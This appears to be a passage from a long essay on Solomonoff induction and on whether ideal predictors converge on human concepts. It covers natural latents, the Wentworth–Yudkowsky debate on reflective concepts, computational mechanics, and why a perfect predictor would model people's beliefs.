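So the objection at the start of this section goes too far if it assumes that a program based on exact physics always gets the most weight. Which program gets more weight depends largely on how varied the data are. A gas law is short, but it predicts only gases. To predict video from a camera that travels the world, a human-style program would also need rules for trees, traffic, weather and faces, while one set of physical laws covers all of them. Each new subject makes the human-style program longer, and every imperfect rule adds to its losses. The physical program needs to state its bridge rule only once. Human-style programs would therefore keep their weight longest when the data are few, coarse or all of one kind, and would lose it sooner on a lifetime of detailed, varied video.

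### Concepts for talking to other people

Besides saving time, shared concepts help people communicate. Two people in the same room see it from different angles, so a description of the image in one person's eye would be of little use to the other, but both can understand and use "The lamp is on the table". People learn most of their concepts from others, so they may think of the world as independent of any viewpoint partly because concepts of that kind are easy to exchange. A lone inductor predicts only its own data and doesn't need to communicate, so it could organise its whole model around its own sensor.

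Even a predictor that never communicates has a reason to use viewpoint-free concepts. A camera that moves around a room records the same table from thousands of angles, and a program can save bits by describing the table once and computing each view from that description. Communication matters more for concepts such as promises, ownership and money, which have no clear physical boundary and work only because people agree on them. An inductor that never deals with anyone would need these concepts, if at all, only to predict the people who use them.

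## When must two accurate predictors share concepts?

A predictor that never talks to anyone might still arrive at human concepts if accurate prediction requires them. However, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the idea that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have quite different inner parts. The count and the billiard table are two such models for Laplace's rule. No data can distinguish such models, so making the same predictions doesn't by itself mean sharing concepts.

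In practice, people's concepts agree far more than this would suggest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If a baby has seen 1,000 objects, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to sort them into dogs and everything else, and each labelled example rules out only half of the remaining ways. The baby must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. They look for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

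### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same two pieces of data, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and give the same probability to every combination of values. Each explains the data with a latent variable, a quantity that neither observes directly. Alice's latent is Λ<sup>A</sup> and Bob's is Λ<sup>B</sup>, and the two may have nothing obvious in common.

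Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to account for everything that connects the two parts of the data. They call this condition mediation. For anyone who knows the latent, the two parts are independent:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The bias of a loaded die mediates between two batches of its rolls. If you don't know the bias, many sixes in one batch lead you to expect many in the other, but once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first.

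Redundancy is the condition that each part of the data is enough to work out the latent. There must be functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> such that

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

For example, any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph is usually enough to tell the bicycle's colour. In the approximate version, someone who has seen only one part may remain uncertain about the latent, but only by a small number of bits.

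A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The usual example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of the gas gives almost the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Chaotic motion has removed any other connection between the molecules in the two chunks, so temperature also mediates. The position of a single molecule is not redundant, because you can't infer it from the other chunk. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is nearly always redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because even when you know the gas is above 20, you can still learn that one chunk is at 80 degrees by measuring the other.

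### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The main theorem says that if Λ mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and another latent Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

This is because *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent once we fix a value of Λ, and so are *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>), since each depends on only one part. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. If Λ′ could still be either red or blue, independence would give some chance that *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) is red while *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) is blue, which never happens. So Λ′ can have only one value once we know Λ.

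If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's, however strange his way of thinking. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, only if hers is natural. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent, since *X*<sub>2</sub> can't reveal anything more about *X*<sub>1</sub> to someone who already knows it, which makes *X*<sub>1</sub> a mediator. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> alone. Bob could equally use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

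The theorem guarantees that Bob can calculate Alice's latent from his own, but it guarantees the reverse only if Bob's latent is natural too. If he tracks every molecule in one chunk of the gas, he can calculate Alice's temperature, but she can't work out from the temperature what each molecule is doing. A Solomonoff inductor whose favoured program simulates atoms is in Bob's position. Its simulation determines the temperature, just as a Game of Life board determines where the gliders are. The theorem therefore shows that the concept can be calculated from the program's simulation, but not that the program uses the concept in its own calculations.

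Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect systems to use natural latents. No mediator contains less information than a natural latent, so a system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions would tend to pass natural latents through it. This argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which has no such bottleneck.

### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give an example of the approximate case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority is approximately redundant, since a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for example, will almost certainly give a majority of heads in both.

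The two batches are likely to have different majorities only if the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias has a 6% chance of being in that range. If it is, seeing one batch leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority in the other; otherwise it leaves almost none. The average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058.

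If someone knows the bias, the theorem limits their uncertainty about Carol's first majority to the mediation error, which is zero, plus twice the redundancy error, for a total of about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell note that a more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it fails to mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have close to 900, and "mostly heads" doesn't convey that. The two batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one of them. A finer summary does better on mediation but worse on redundancy. If Carol records the first batch's share of heads to the nearest tenth, her record leaves only about 0.9 of the 3.9 bits unexplained, but someone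 who has seen only the second batch would have almost half a bit of uncertainty about what she recorded.

The exact bias mediates perfectly, but even 2,000 flips don't determine its value. An earlier version of the theory allowed latents like this, which stay uncertain even given all the data. Wentworth and Lorell call them stochastic, and found that they gave weaker guarantees of translation. The 2025 theorem requires latents that the data determine, at least approximately. The blog version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too, so the new requirement would exclude little. Wentworth and Lorell later withdrew the proof because of a "fatal flaw", and the problem is still open. We therefore don't know how many of the cases that seemed to fit the older theory also fit the new one.

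### Two Solomonoff inductors in a bar

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with program lengths. In its opening story, a Solomonoff inductor in a foreign bar points to another customer's drink and asks for one of those. The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, checks by pointing to a picture on the menu, and then serves what the customer expected. They have agreed on a category from two examples. If the customer had classed drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer might have ordered a blue drink and received a pink one.

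Let each drink be a string of data, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>. A description of the drinks consists of a common part Λ and a remainder φ<sub>*i*</sub> for each drink, and the machine computes *x*<sub>*i*</sub> from Λ and φ<sub>*i*</sub>. The two conditions become

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad |\Lambda|+|\varphi_1|+\dots+|\varphi_n|\ \approx\ K(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad |\Lambda|+|\varphi_i|\ \approx\ K(x_i)\quad\text{for every } i$$

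where the remainders may differ between the two conditions. Mediation means that the common part belongs to a nearly shortest description of all the drinks together. Redundancy means that it also belongs to a nearly shortest description of each drink on its own.

Suppose two drinks have the same 1,000-bit recipe, and each also has 300 random bits of detail, such as the positions of its bubbles. These numbers are invented, and we can ignore small overheads.

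| Common part | Both drinks | First drink alone | Second drink alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe | 1,600 bits | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| The recipe and the first drink's bubbles | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Half the recipe | 2,100 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Shortest possible | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Only the recipe reaches the minimum in every column. Adding one drink's bubbles makes the description of the other drink longer than necessary, and leaving out half the recipe means writing that half twice when describing both drinks.

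The theorem carries over. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, a short program computes Λ′ from Λ. Its length is at most a few multiples of the approximation errors, plus terms that grow only logarithmically. So if the customer and the bartender both find natural latents for the same drinks, each can use a short program to convert the other's latents into their own.

We learn more about an ideal predictor from this result than from the probabilistic theorem. In that theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the function that converts Bob's into Alice's could be extremely complicated, whereas here it has a short program. One way to satisfy mediation is to use a shortest program for the whole dataset as the common part, and an index number for each drink as its remainder. So even if an inductor has a single program for all the data, with no separate part for the recipe, a little code is enough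 to extract the recipe. If trees had a natural latent of this kind, the code for extracting the concept of a tree from a physical simulation would be much shorter than a definition of "tree" written from scratch.

Short code can still be slow. Some of the programs in proofs of this type run every program of a given length and wait for particular ones to stop, which could take longer than the age of the universe. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) raised a similar objection to Wentworth's earlier work, which measured only how much information a representation contains. Its example is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. A message scrambled with this function keeps all its information, but nobody can read it. Wentworth agreed that a theory of shared concepts also has to deal with how minds encode them.

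### What the two agents must already share

The bar story assumes that both inductors use the same universal machine. If they don't, the approximation errors grow by the length of an emulator. With a 500-bit emulator, the theorem still gives a meaningful guarantee about a 1-million-bit recipe but none about a 200-bit one, because a 500-bit program could contain the whole 200-bit recipe.

Both theorems also assume that the agents predict the same data, but a webcam and a human eye never deliver the same bits. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only on some of the observables, so we could restrict the comparison to events that both agents can detect, such as a lamp going out. However, we already need a description that applies to both streams of data to say that they record the same event.

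The agents must also divide the data in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner show why with an example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. We can tell which side they are on from either particle's position, so this information is redundant. But we could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. We can then tell the side from the centre of mass but not from the distance, so the information is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

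Wentworth replied that the locality of physical influences suggests how to divide the universe into variables. In his view, it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a variable, but not to mix the states of five regions that are far apart. How an agent encodes what happens within a region makes no difference to the theory. The critics were not persuaded. They considered the centre of mass a reasonable variable, and pointed out that many local changes of description, applied successively to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to one that mixes distant regions.

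Wentworth's reply also helps an inductor less than a physicist, because it relies on regions of space in the world, and an inductor has these only if its hypotheses already describe a world in space. Without such hypotheses, an inductor could still compare parts of its data, such as two video frames or two patches of pixels, because it receives the data in order.

Another approach tries to avoid dividing the data at all. It starts from the algorithmic Markov condition, which applies the idea of a causal graph to strings. The arrows in the graph indicate which strings to compute from which, and the condition holds if this order gives a shortest description of all the strings together:

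$$K(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \approx\ \sum_i K(x_i\mid\text{parents of }x_i)$$

The generalisation replaces the strings with whole world models, which are functions from observations to predictions or actions. The task is to build all the models from component functions that are as short as possible in total. Suppose that in the shortest construction, Alice's and Bob's models pass their observations through the same component, which calculates what to believe about strawberries, and differ only in what they do with the result. On this proposal, Alice and Bob share the concept of a strawberry. We could in principle establish this from their behaviour alone.

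The proposal finds structure by comparing models that differ. If Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions from the same data, one program can serve as both models, and the comparison reveals no parts within it. Quine's problem concerns this case. The method also finds the best joint description of two minds, which either mind may not use.

### When no natural latent exists

Two variables have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either variable alone, and the variables are independent given that quantity. Many pairs don't meet this condition. Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> is a fair coin toss and *X*<sub>2</sub> is a noisy copy of it, correct 90% of the time. Because all four combinations can occur, only a constant can be determined with certainty from either variable alone, and the variables are still correlated given a constant.

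Allowing approximation doesn't help much here. If we choose *X*<sub>1</sub> as the latent, mediation is exact, but someone who has seen only *X*<sub>2</sub> is still uncertain about the latent by 0.47 bits. If we choose a constant, redundancy is exact, but 0.53 bits of shared information remain unexplained. These errors are large for variables that have only 1 bit each.

The condition is harder to satisfy with more than two pieces of data. According to a comment on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, most sets of strings have no natural latent, because having one requires any information shared by two of the strings to be present in all of them. Suppose that the first and second drinks share only a garnish, and the second and third share only a type of glass. The common part would have to include both the garnish and the glass to mediate, but it could not include either and be redundant,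 because neither is common to all three drinks.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* handles variety by sorting the drinks into groups, each with its own natural latent and no information in common with the others. If such a sorting exists, it is unique apart from borderline cases, because drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. Two inductors that look for such a sorting will therefore find the same one. A reviewer complained that the post contains no rigorous example of such a natural latent, but suggested that feeding random strings to a fixed program should produce one, much as the invented recipe does.

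Different kinds of real drinks have features in common. Beer and tea are both mostly water, and both come in containers that people can lift. The proposed solution is to treat these shared features as background knowledge and consider only what remains. The two inductors must then have the same background knowledge, and the post's best guess is that natural latents organise most of that too. Two customers who have spent years in similar bars could plausibly share this background, but it is less plausible that a person would share it with an inductor that has only ever received a stream of pixels, since whether they would is the question at issue.

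Some familiar concepts don't seem to fit the definition of a natural latent. A reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor make three things, but nobody could work that out by examining the rug alone. Other concepts may depend on what someone wants. The reviewer who asked for examples noted that people sort things by the features that matter to their decisions, which the definition leaves out. A customer who can't drink alcohol has a reason to sort drinks by alcohol content even if another sorting compresses the data better.

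### From theorem to hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is much broader than these theorems. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, summarizes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain fairly small summaries that are useful for prediction. Chan, Lang and Jenner split the hypothesis into several claims. One is that most systems use the same limited set of abstractions, and another is that this set is roughly discrete, so its members don't blend into one another. The hypothesis also claims that any general intelligence can learn any of these abstractions, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept after seeing it a few times. It further claims that people and machine-learning systems both use these abstractions, and that all of them are functions of information that many parts of the world contain redundantly.

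Their main criticism in 2023 was that the theorems supported few of these claims. None showed that minds of any particular kind would come to use the same abstractions, or that the abstractions are discrete. Any patch of a spinning gear, for example, reveals the gear's rotation speed and temperature, but also their sum or any other mixture of the two. The 2025 theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it treats two latents as equivalent if each determines the other. A mind that thinks in terms of speed and temperature is therefore equivalent to one that thinks in terms of their sum and difference, even though the two minds could only translate each other's concepts, not share them.

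Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the early results concerned infinite limits. One of these results, the telephone theorem, is about information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. In the long run, each piece of information either survives perfectly or disappears. But the concepts people use concern information at intermediate points in the chain. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy.

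Another critic examined a related theorem about what one can still recover after repeatedly resampling a system's variables one at a time. It required infinitely many variables, and he could not see how it applied to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth conceded that the theory needed finite versions and said these had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem does apply to finite data and gives explicit error bounds. It doesn't address the same critic's other complaint, that the mathematics assumes small summaries exist when the interesting question is why they so often do.

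This critic shares much of Wentworth's hope, and his example works well for an ideal reasoner. Suppose we want to predict how fast a particular molecule in a box of gas will be moving a long time from now. If we know the starting positions and speeds of all the molecules with extreme precision, we can simulate the whole gas. Otherwise, the best forecast is a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy. Being somewhat cleverer doesn't help, because knowing more than the average energy doesn't improve the forecast unless we know the complete microscopic state.

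An inductor whose sensors don't record the starting positions can do no better, as with the sealed box of gas in the previous section. Its forecasts for the molecule would depend on the data almost entirely through the energy, whether or not any of its programs has a variable for energy. Unlimited computation doesn't remove the reason to share concepts like energy.

The same critic doubts that most concepts are like this. He expects that a definition of "natural" loose enough to include windows would also include a vast number of other things, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of these it pays attention to. Even thermodynamics depends partly on choices about which microscopic states to treat as the same.

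How natural a concept is can also depend on what else exists. The DNA sequence of one tree is a good guide to the sequences of related trees, but if the Earth were destroyed and only that tree survived, most of its sequence would be useless for predicting anything far away. Otherwise arbitrary categories, such as prices and borders, become useful for predicting events elsewhere if enough influential people use them.

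### Electrons, effort and values

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about which human concepts an artificial mind would share. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of their differences about AI come from this one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI would not build its thoughts from human concepts and would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth expects that most human concepts have faithful and fairly short translations into the terms of a powerful AI. He thought there was about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky was basically right on this point, and that if so, people could hardly specify any goal for such a system in their own terms.

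Yudkowsky's answer in the comments on the same post was more moderate than his earlier statement. He expected some overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts connected with actions and with what one can do to things, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

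Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". How easy a proof is depends on who is reading it, and people judge this partly by the effort it takes them. He suggested that an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead have several categories for the methods that solve a problem, or only a distinction between what it can predict and what it can't. He allowed that "easy to understand" might still be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI. Solomonoff induction is an extreme case, because no calculation is harder for it than any other.

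Asked for more examples, a commenter listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another commenter objected to "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple was never married, while others would say they had been. One can answer this by stating whose rules apply, since "married under Catholic law" has the same boundary whoever uses the phrase.

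Some commenters proposed treating every reflective concept this way. For example, "easy to understand" becomes "easy for Alice to understand", a fact about Alice that an observer with a very different mind could learn by watching where she slows down and which mistakes she makes. In the theorem's terms, the proofs Alice reads on Monday and on Thursday are two parts of the data, and an observer could roughly infer what she finds easy from either one.

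But the translation changes the concept. Alice normally decides whether a proof is easy by noticing how hard she is working, not by watching herself from outside. Her sense of effort is not part of the data another agent predicts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. At most, the theorem could show that two observers who both predict Alice would have equivalent concepts of what is easy for her. It doesn't show that either observer has a concept that plays the same role in their own thinking as Alice's does in hers.

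Yudkowsky counts human values among the heavily reflective concepts. One commenter explained this by saying that people care a great deal about their own experiences, such as pain and delight, and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe refers to the robot only if the robot is blue. If Yudkowsky's ranking is right, step 5 of the simplicity-prior argument is most plausible for concepts such as electrons and least plausible for the concepts that step 6 requires.

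Another commenter asked whether the same reasoning would make two people alien to each other, since their brains differ too. Others replied that human brains share most of their architecture, so people differ from each other much less than a person differs from an AI. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure how much difference makes two minds alien to each other.

Wentworth responded about a year and a half later that an AI would obviously not use "easy to understand" the way people do. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict people, though he wasn't confident. Such a mind would use the concept very differently, so our intuitions about how people use it would be a poor guide. He added that many of the first tasks he would want a powerful AI to do are in science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts.

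Wentworth had also come to doubt another of Yudkowsky's examples, corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to accept correction from the people who built it. Yudkowsky defines it as the way an AI that knew it was prone to errors would want an AI it built to behave. This definition is reflective, but Wentworth pointed out that the same behaviour might also have a non-reflective description. Similarly, "the number I am thinking of" describes a number by referring to the speaker's mind, but if the number is seven, it can also be described without mentioning the speaker.

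## Why would a perfect predictor model people and other minds?

Step 5 of the simplicity-prior argument includes the claim that the favoured model contains a model of human minds. The predictor can have such a model without thinking the way people do, as the example of Alice's proofs showed.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People produce part of the data, by speaking, writing and acting.
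2. What they do next depends on what they know, remember and want.
3. A predictor that ignores this dependence makes worse forecasts than one that uses it.
4. The best predictor therefore keeps track of what people know, remember and want.

Premise 1 holds for a camera in a kitchen but not for one on the far side of the Moon. Premise 2 is common sense. Even someone who doubts that beliefs and desires exist can accept that what people say depends on what they have seen and heard. The conclusion is the difficult part because "keeps track of" is vague. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, can make it more precise.

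### Causal states

Every prediction method sorts pasts into groups, as *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out. Laplace's rule, for example, makes the same forecasts after any two pasts with the same number of ones and zeros. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, look for the grouping that gives the best forecasts with the least memory. They call its groups causal states. Two pasts *x* and *x*′ belong to the same causal state exactly when

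$$P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x')\qquad\text{for every possible future }y\text{ of any length}$$

A fair coin has only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The sequence 010101… has two, one after each 0 and one after each 1. Storing the state takes 0 bits for the coin and 1 bit for the alternating sequence.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the entire past, and that any grouping of pasts that predicts equally well must separate different causal states, except for pasts that have zero probability. Suppose the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.8 after one past and 0.2 after another, and the two pasts are equally common. A predictor that can't tell them apart can do no better than forecast 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per prediction instead of 0.72. The causal states are therefore the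 coarsest grouping that predicts as well as the entire past, as *What Is a Macrostate?* explains. Any other grouping that predicts as well with as little memory is the same grouping with different labels.

To apply this to a person, suppose Ruth is organising a surprise party for a colleague, and the predictor's data include every message sent in her office. In one version of the record, Ben tells Clara about the party in a group chat that Ruth reads. In another, he tells her in a private message. Clara then asks Ruth what she is doing on Saturday. Ruth will probably mention the party in the first version and make up an excuse in the second. Because the forecasts differ, the best predictor must be in different states after the two records. Clara knows about the party in both, so the difference lies in what Ruth believes Clara knows.

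The predictor needs this distinction even if Clara doesn't ask for another month. Two pasts can lead to the same probabilities for the next thousand messages and to different ones after that. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a predictor could merge these pasts to save memory if it only had to predict the next thousand messages, but not if it had to predict the whole future.

If a person's past conveys a million bits of information about their future, an optimal predictor must also retain at least a million bits from that past, however it is built. At the start, the predictor has seen too little to know which causal state the process is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes the transient states that a predictor passes through while it synchronises with the process. Getting to know Ruth is similar, because many possible Ruths fit the first few messages and fewer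 fit as the record grows.

These theorems assume that the probabilities stay the same over time and that the predictor knows them exactly. Human lives don't meet the first condition, since people learn, age and die. But the step that matters for Ruth needs neither condition. If a predictor is in the same state after two different pasts, it makes the same forecasts after both, so if the true probabilities differ, its forecasts must be wrong after at least one of them.

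The theorem requires only that the forecasts differ when Ruth's beliefs make a difference to the data. It doesn't specify how the predictor calculates them. A predictor that stores the complete record can distinguish any two different pasts, so it satisfies the theorem without analyzing Ruth. Solomonoff induction is such a predictor, because its forecasts depend on all the data so far.

### What it costs to ignore a belief

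We can calculate how much accuracy is at stake. Suppose colleagues ask Ruth about her Saturday 1,000 times. She mentions the party to 95% of the people she thinks know about it, and lets it slip to 5% of the people she thinks don't. Of the askers, 40% know and Ruth thinks they do, 15% have found out without her noticing, and 45% don't know.

Overall, Ruth mentions the party in 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 41% of her answers. A predictor that knows only this average has an expected loss per answer of

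$$-0.41\log_2 0.41-0.59\log_2 0.59\approx 0.977\text{ bits}$$

If a predictor correctly represents who Ruth thinks is in on the secret, only her slips and omissions remain uncertain. It forecasts 95% or 5%, with an expected loss of 0.286 bits either way. A predictor that tracks who has actually heard about the party but ignores Ruth's beliefs falls in between. When the asker has heard about the party, this predictor has to average over the people Ruth would tell and the people she would try to deceive, so it forecasts about 70%.

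| What the predictor tracks | Loss per answer | Loss over 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often Ruth mentions the party | 0.977 bits | 977 bits |
| Who has heard about the party | 0.610 bits | 610 bits |
| Who Ruth thinks has heard about it | 0.286 bits | 286 bits |

Tracking Ruth's beliefs saves about 690 bits compared with the average, and 324 bits compared with tracking the facts.

People's goals matter in the same way. A good chess player might play the best move 90% of the time against adults but only 20% of the time against his young daughter, because his skill is the same but he wants her to win. If half his moves are in games against her, a predictor that uses his average of 55% loses about 0.4 bits more per move than one that knows what he is trying to do.

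Such savings matter to Solomonoff induction only if they exceed the length of the extra code that produces them. If tracking Ruth's beliefs takes 5,000 more bits of code than using her average, the longer program gets more weight only after about 7,250 answers, so 1,000 answers from her are too few. But other people also hide things from those they think don't know, and the same general rule can help predict them. If that rule takes 5,000 bits and each of 100 people adds 100 bits of detail, the code comes to 15,000 bits. With 1,000 answers from each person, it saves 69,000 bits on the answers. The point in Yudkowsky's dialogue about Abraham Lincoln was similar: once a program models people in general, adding one more person takes little code.

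The bound on extra loss applies to any program that predicts Ruth, whether a rule about secrets or a complete simulation of her brain. Solomonoff induction loses at most a fixed number of bits more than that program, and the number would be much larger for the brain simulation.

A commenter on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a repost of Yudkowsky's dialogue, wrote that a program that explains all our observations would seem to need at least as much intelligence as anyone we meet, since those observations include other people. This is plausible for a program that predicts a long, clever conversation as well as possible, but too strong for people we merely pass in the street, because little of their intelligence affects what we see.

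### Predictors and imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that human ability is not enough to predict the people who produce the data, even if they have only human abilities themselves. GPTs are language models that learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and he considers how hard this task is when the text is everything on the internet.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can easily produce a line by multiplying two primes, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have 300 digits each, a predictor that can't factor the product may lose nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime. A predictor that can factor it loses at most about one bit, for the order of the two. Factoring large numbers is impractically slow on ordinary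 computers, but a program that does it is short, so the task is easy for Solomonoff induction.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A results section tells the reader what happened in an experiment, and predicting it can require knowing more about nature than the scientists did when they started. A writer can spend an hour on a verse that the predictor has to anticipate word by word. Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo", which takes no skill. A predictor that gave this word a probability of 20% in advance would lose only 2.3 bits, whereas one that treated all five-letter strings as equally likely would lose 23.5. To do that much better, the first predictor would have to know a great deal about the speaker.

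Predicting what a particular person will write can be much harder than writing something that could pass for a person's work. Yudkowsky went further and called the training task harder than "being an actual human". Commenters on his essay objected that being human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since more intelligent people do better at many of the things people try to do. One reviewer accepted that human ability isn't enough to predict all text perfectly, but thought the essay gave little support to its title. We also can't tell what kind of system training produces just from the fact that the training task is prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are also predictors in this sense, because their brains predict sensory data.

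A predictor can also be used as an imitator by drawing the next word at random according to its probabilities, adding that word to the text and repeating. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the writer janus, who calls models trained to predict "simulators" because they can generate whole sequences of events in this way. The argument about Ruth doesn't depend on the name. Drawing answers from a forecast of what she would say would produce a convincing imitation of her, but only if the forecast were accurate.

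A predictor can also predict an error without making it. A strong chess player may see that a beginner hasn't noticed the threat to her queen and predict that she will leave it where it is, while knowing that this is a mistake. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play their mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. A predictor of human speech would need to forecast false beliefs, bad arithmetic and wishful thinking, but these errors don't have to affect its other predictions.

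### How much of a mind must the predictor track?

The argument requires a predictor to model only the details that affect the data. If Ruth secretly dislikes her office chair and this never changes anything she does, a predictor of the office's messages can ignore it. The best possible predictor must allow for her dislike if there is any chance that someone will ask about it. But if that chance is one in a million and knowing about the chair would reduce the prediction loss by 1 bit, the expected loss from ignoring it is a millionth of a bit. Solomonoff induction would also have almost no evidence of her dislike to learn from.

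The data stream also doesn't have to reveal which state a person is in. A causal state is a group of observed pasts, and those pasts may leave it uncertain whether Ruth read the group chat. The best predictor then has to combine the forecasts for both cases, weighted by their probabilities. In general, it tracks the evidence about her mind, which can fall far short of a complete description.

The argument applies equally to any other system that the predictor's data depend on, such as an alien, an ant colony or a government. A dog that hears its lead being taken down behaves differently from one that doesn't, so a predictor of the dog needs to track whether it heard the lead. A chess program's next move depends on the position and on its search settings. A thermostat has a target temperature that an observer can infer from when the heating comes on. Human minds matter more only to the extent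 that they influence the data more, as they do in internet text.

The argument also doesn't show that beliefs and desires appear as separate parts of the model. Suppose one program stores a bit for whether Ruth thinks Clara knows the secret and a bit for whether Ruth still wants to keep it. A second program stores the first bit and a bit for whether the two answers match. Both programs hold the same information and can make the same forecasts, but only the first has a part that corresponds to what Ruth wants. The uniqueness theorem for causal states doesn't distinguish between them, because their states are the same except for the labels. Separating what someone wants from their errors in reasoning is harder still, which a later section discusses.

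There is some reason to expect a short program to contain something like a belief. Ruth could learn from the group chat that Clara knows about the party, or by overhearing her, or from a message that Ben deletes a minute later. Each of these events would change many of Ruth's later answers in a similar way. A program can be shorter if they all set one variable, "Ruth thinks Clara knows", which it then uses wherever it matters. This variable is coarser than a causal state, since the events also have different effects (Ruth might ask Ben why he deleted his message). Folk psychology may be useful because it allows this kind of shortening.

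But with unlimited computation, the competing programs include some that simulate the physics of the office. In such a program, light from Ruth's screen enters her eyes in one history and not in the other, so her simulated brain ends up in a different state and she gives different answers. The program needs no variable for her belief and no code specifically about people. It still satisfies the argument's conclusion, more literally than one might have intended, because its calculations include a working copy of Ruth's brain.

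### Would a detailed model of a person be a person?

If a predictor simulates Ruth's brain in enough detail, the simulated Ruth may have experiences of her own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mindcrime" for cases in which a machine's internal processes do moral harm, for example by containing conscious beings who suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, by Yudkowsky and others, gives the unrealistic example of Solomonoff induction, some of whose hypotheses simulate people's whole environment.

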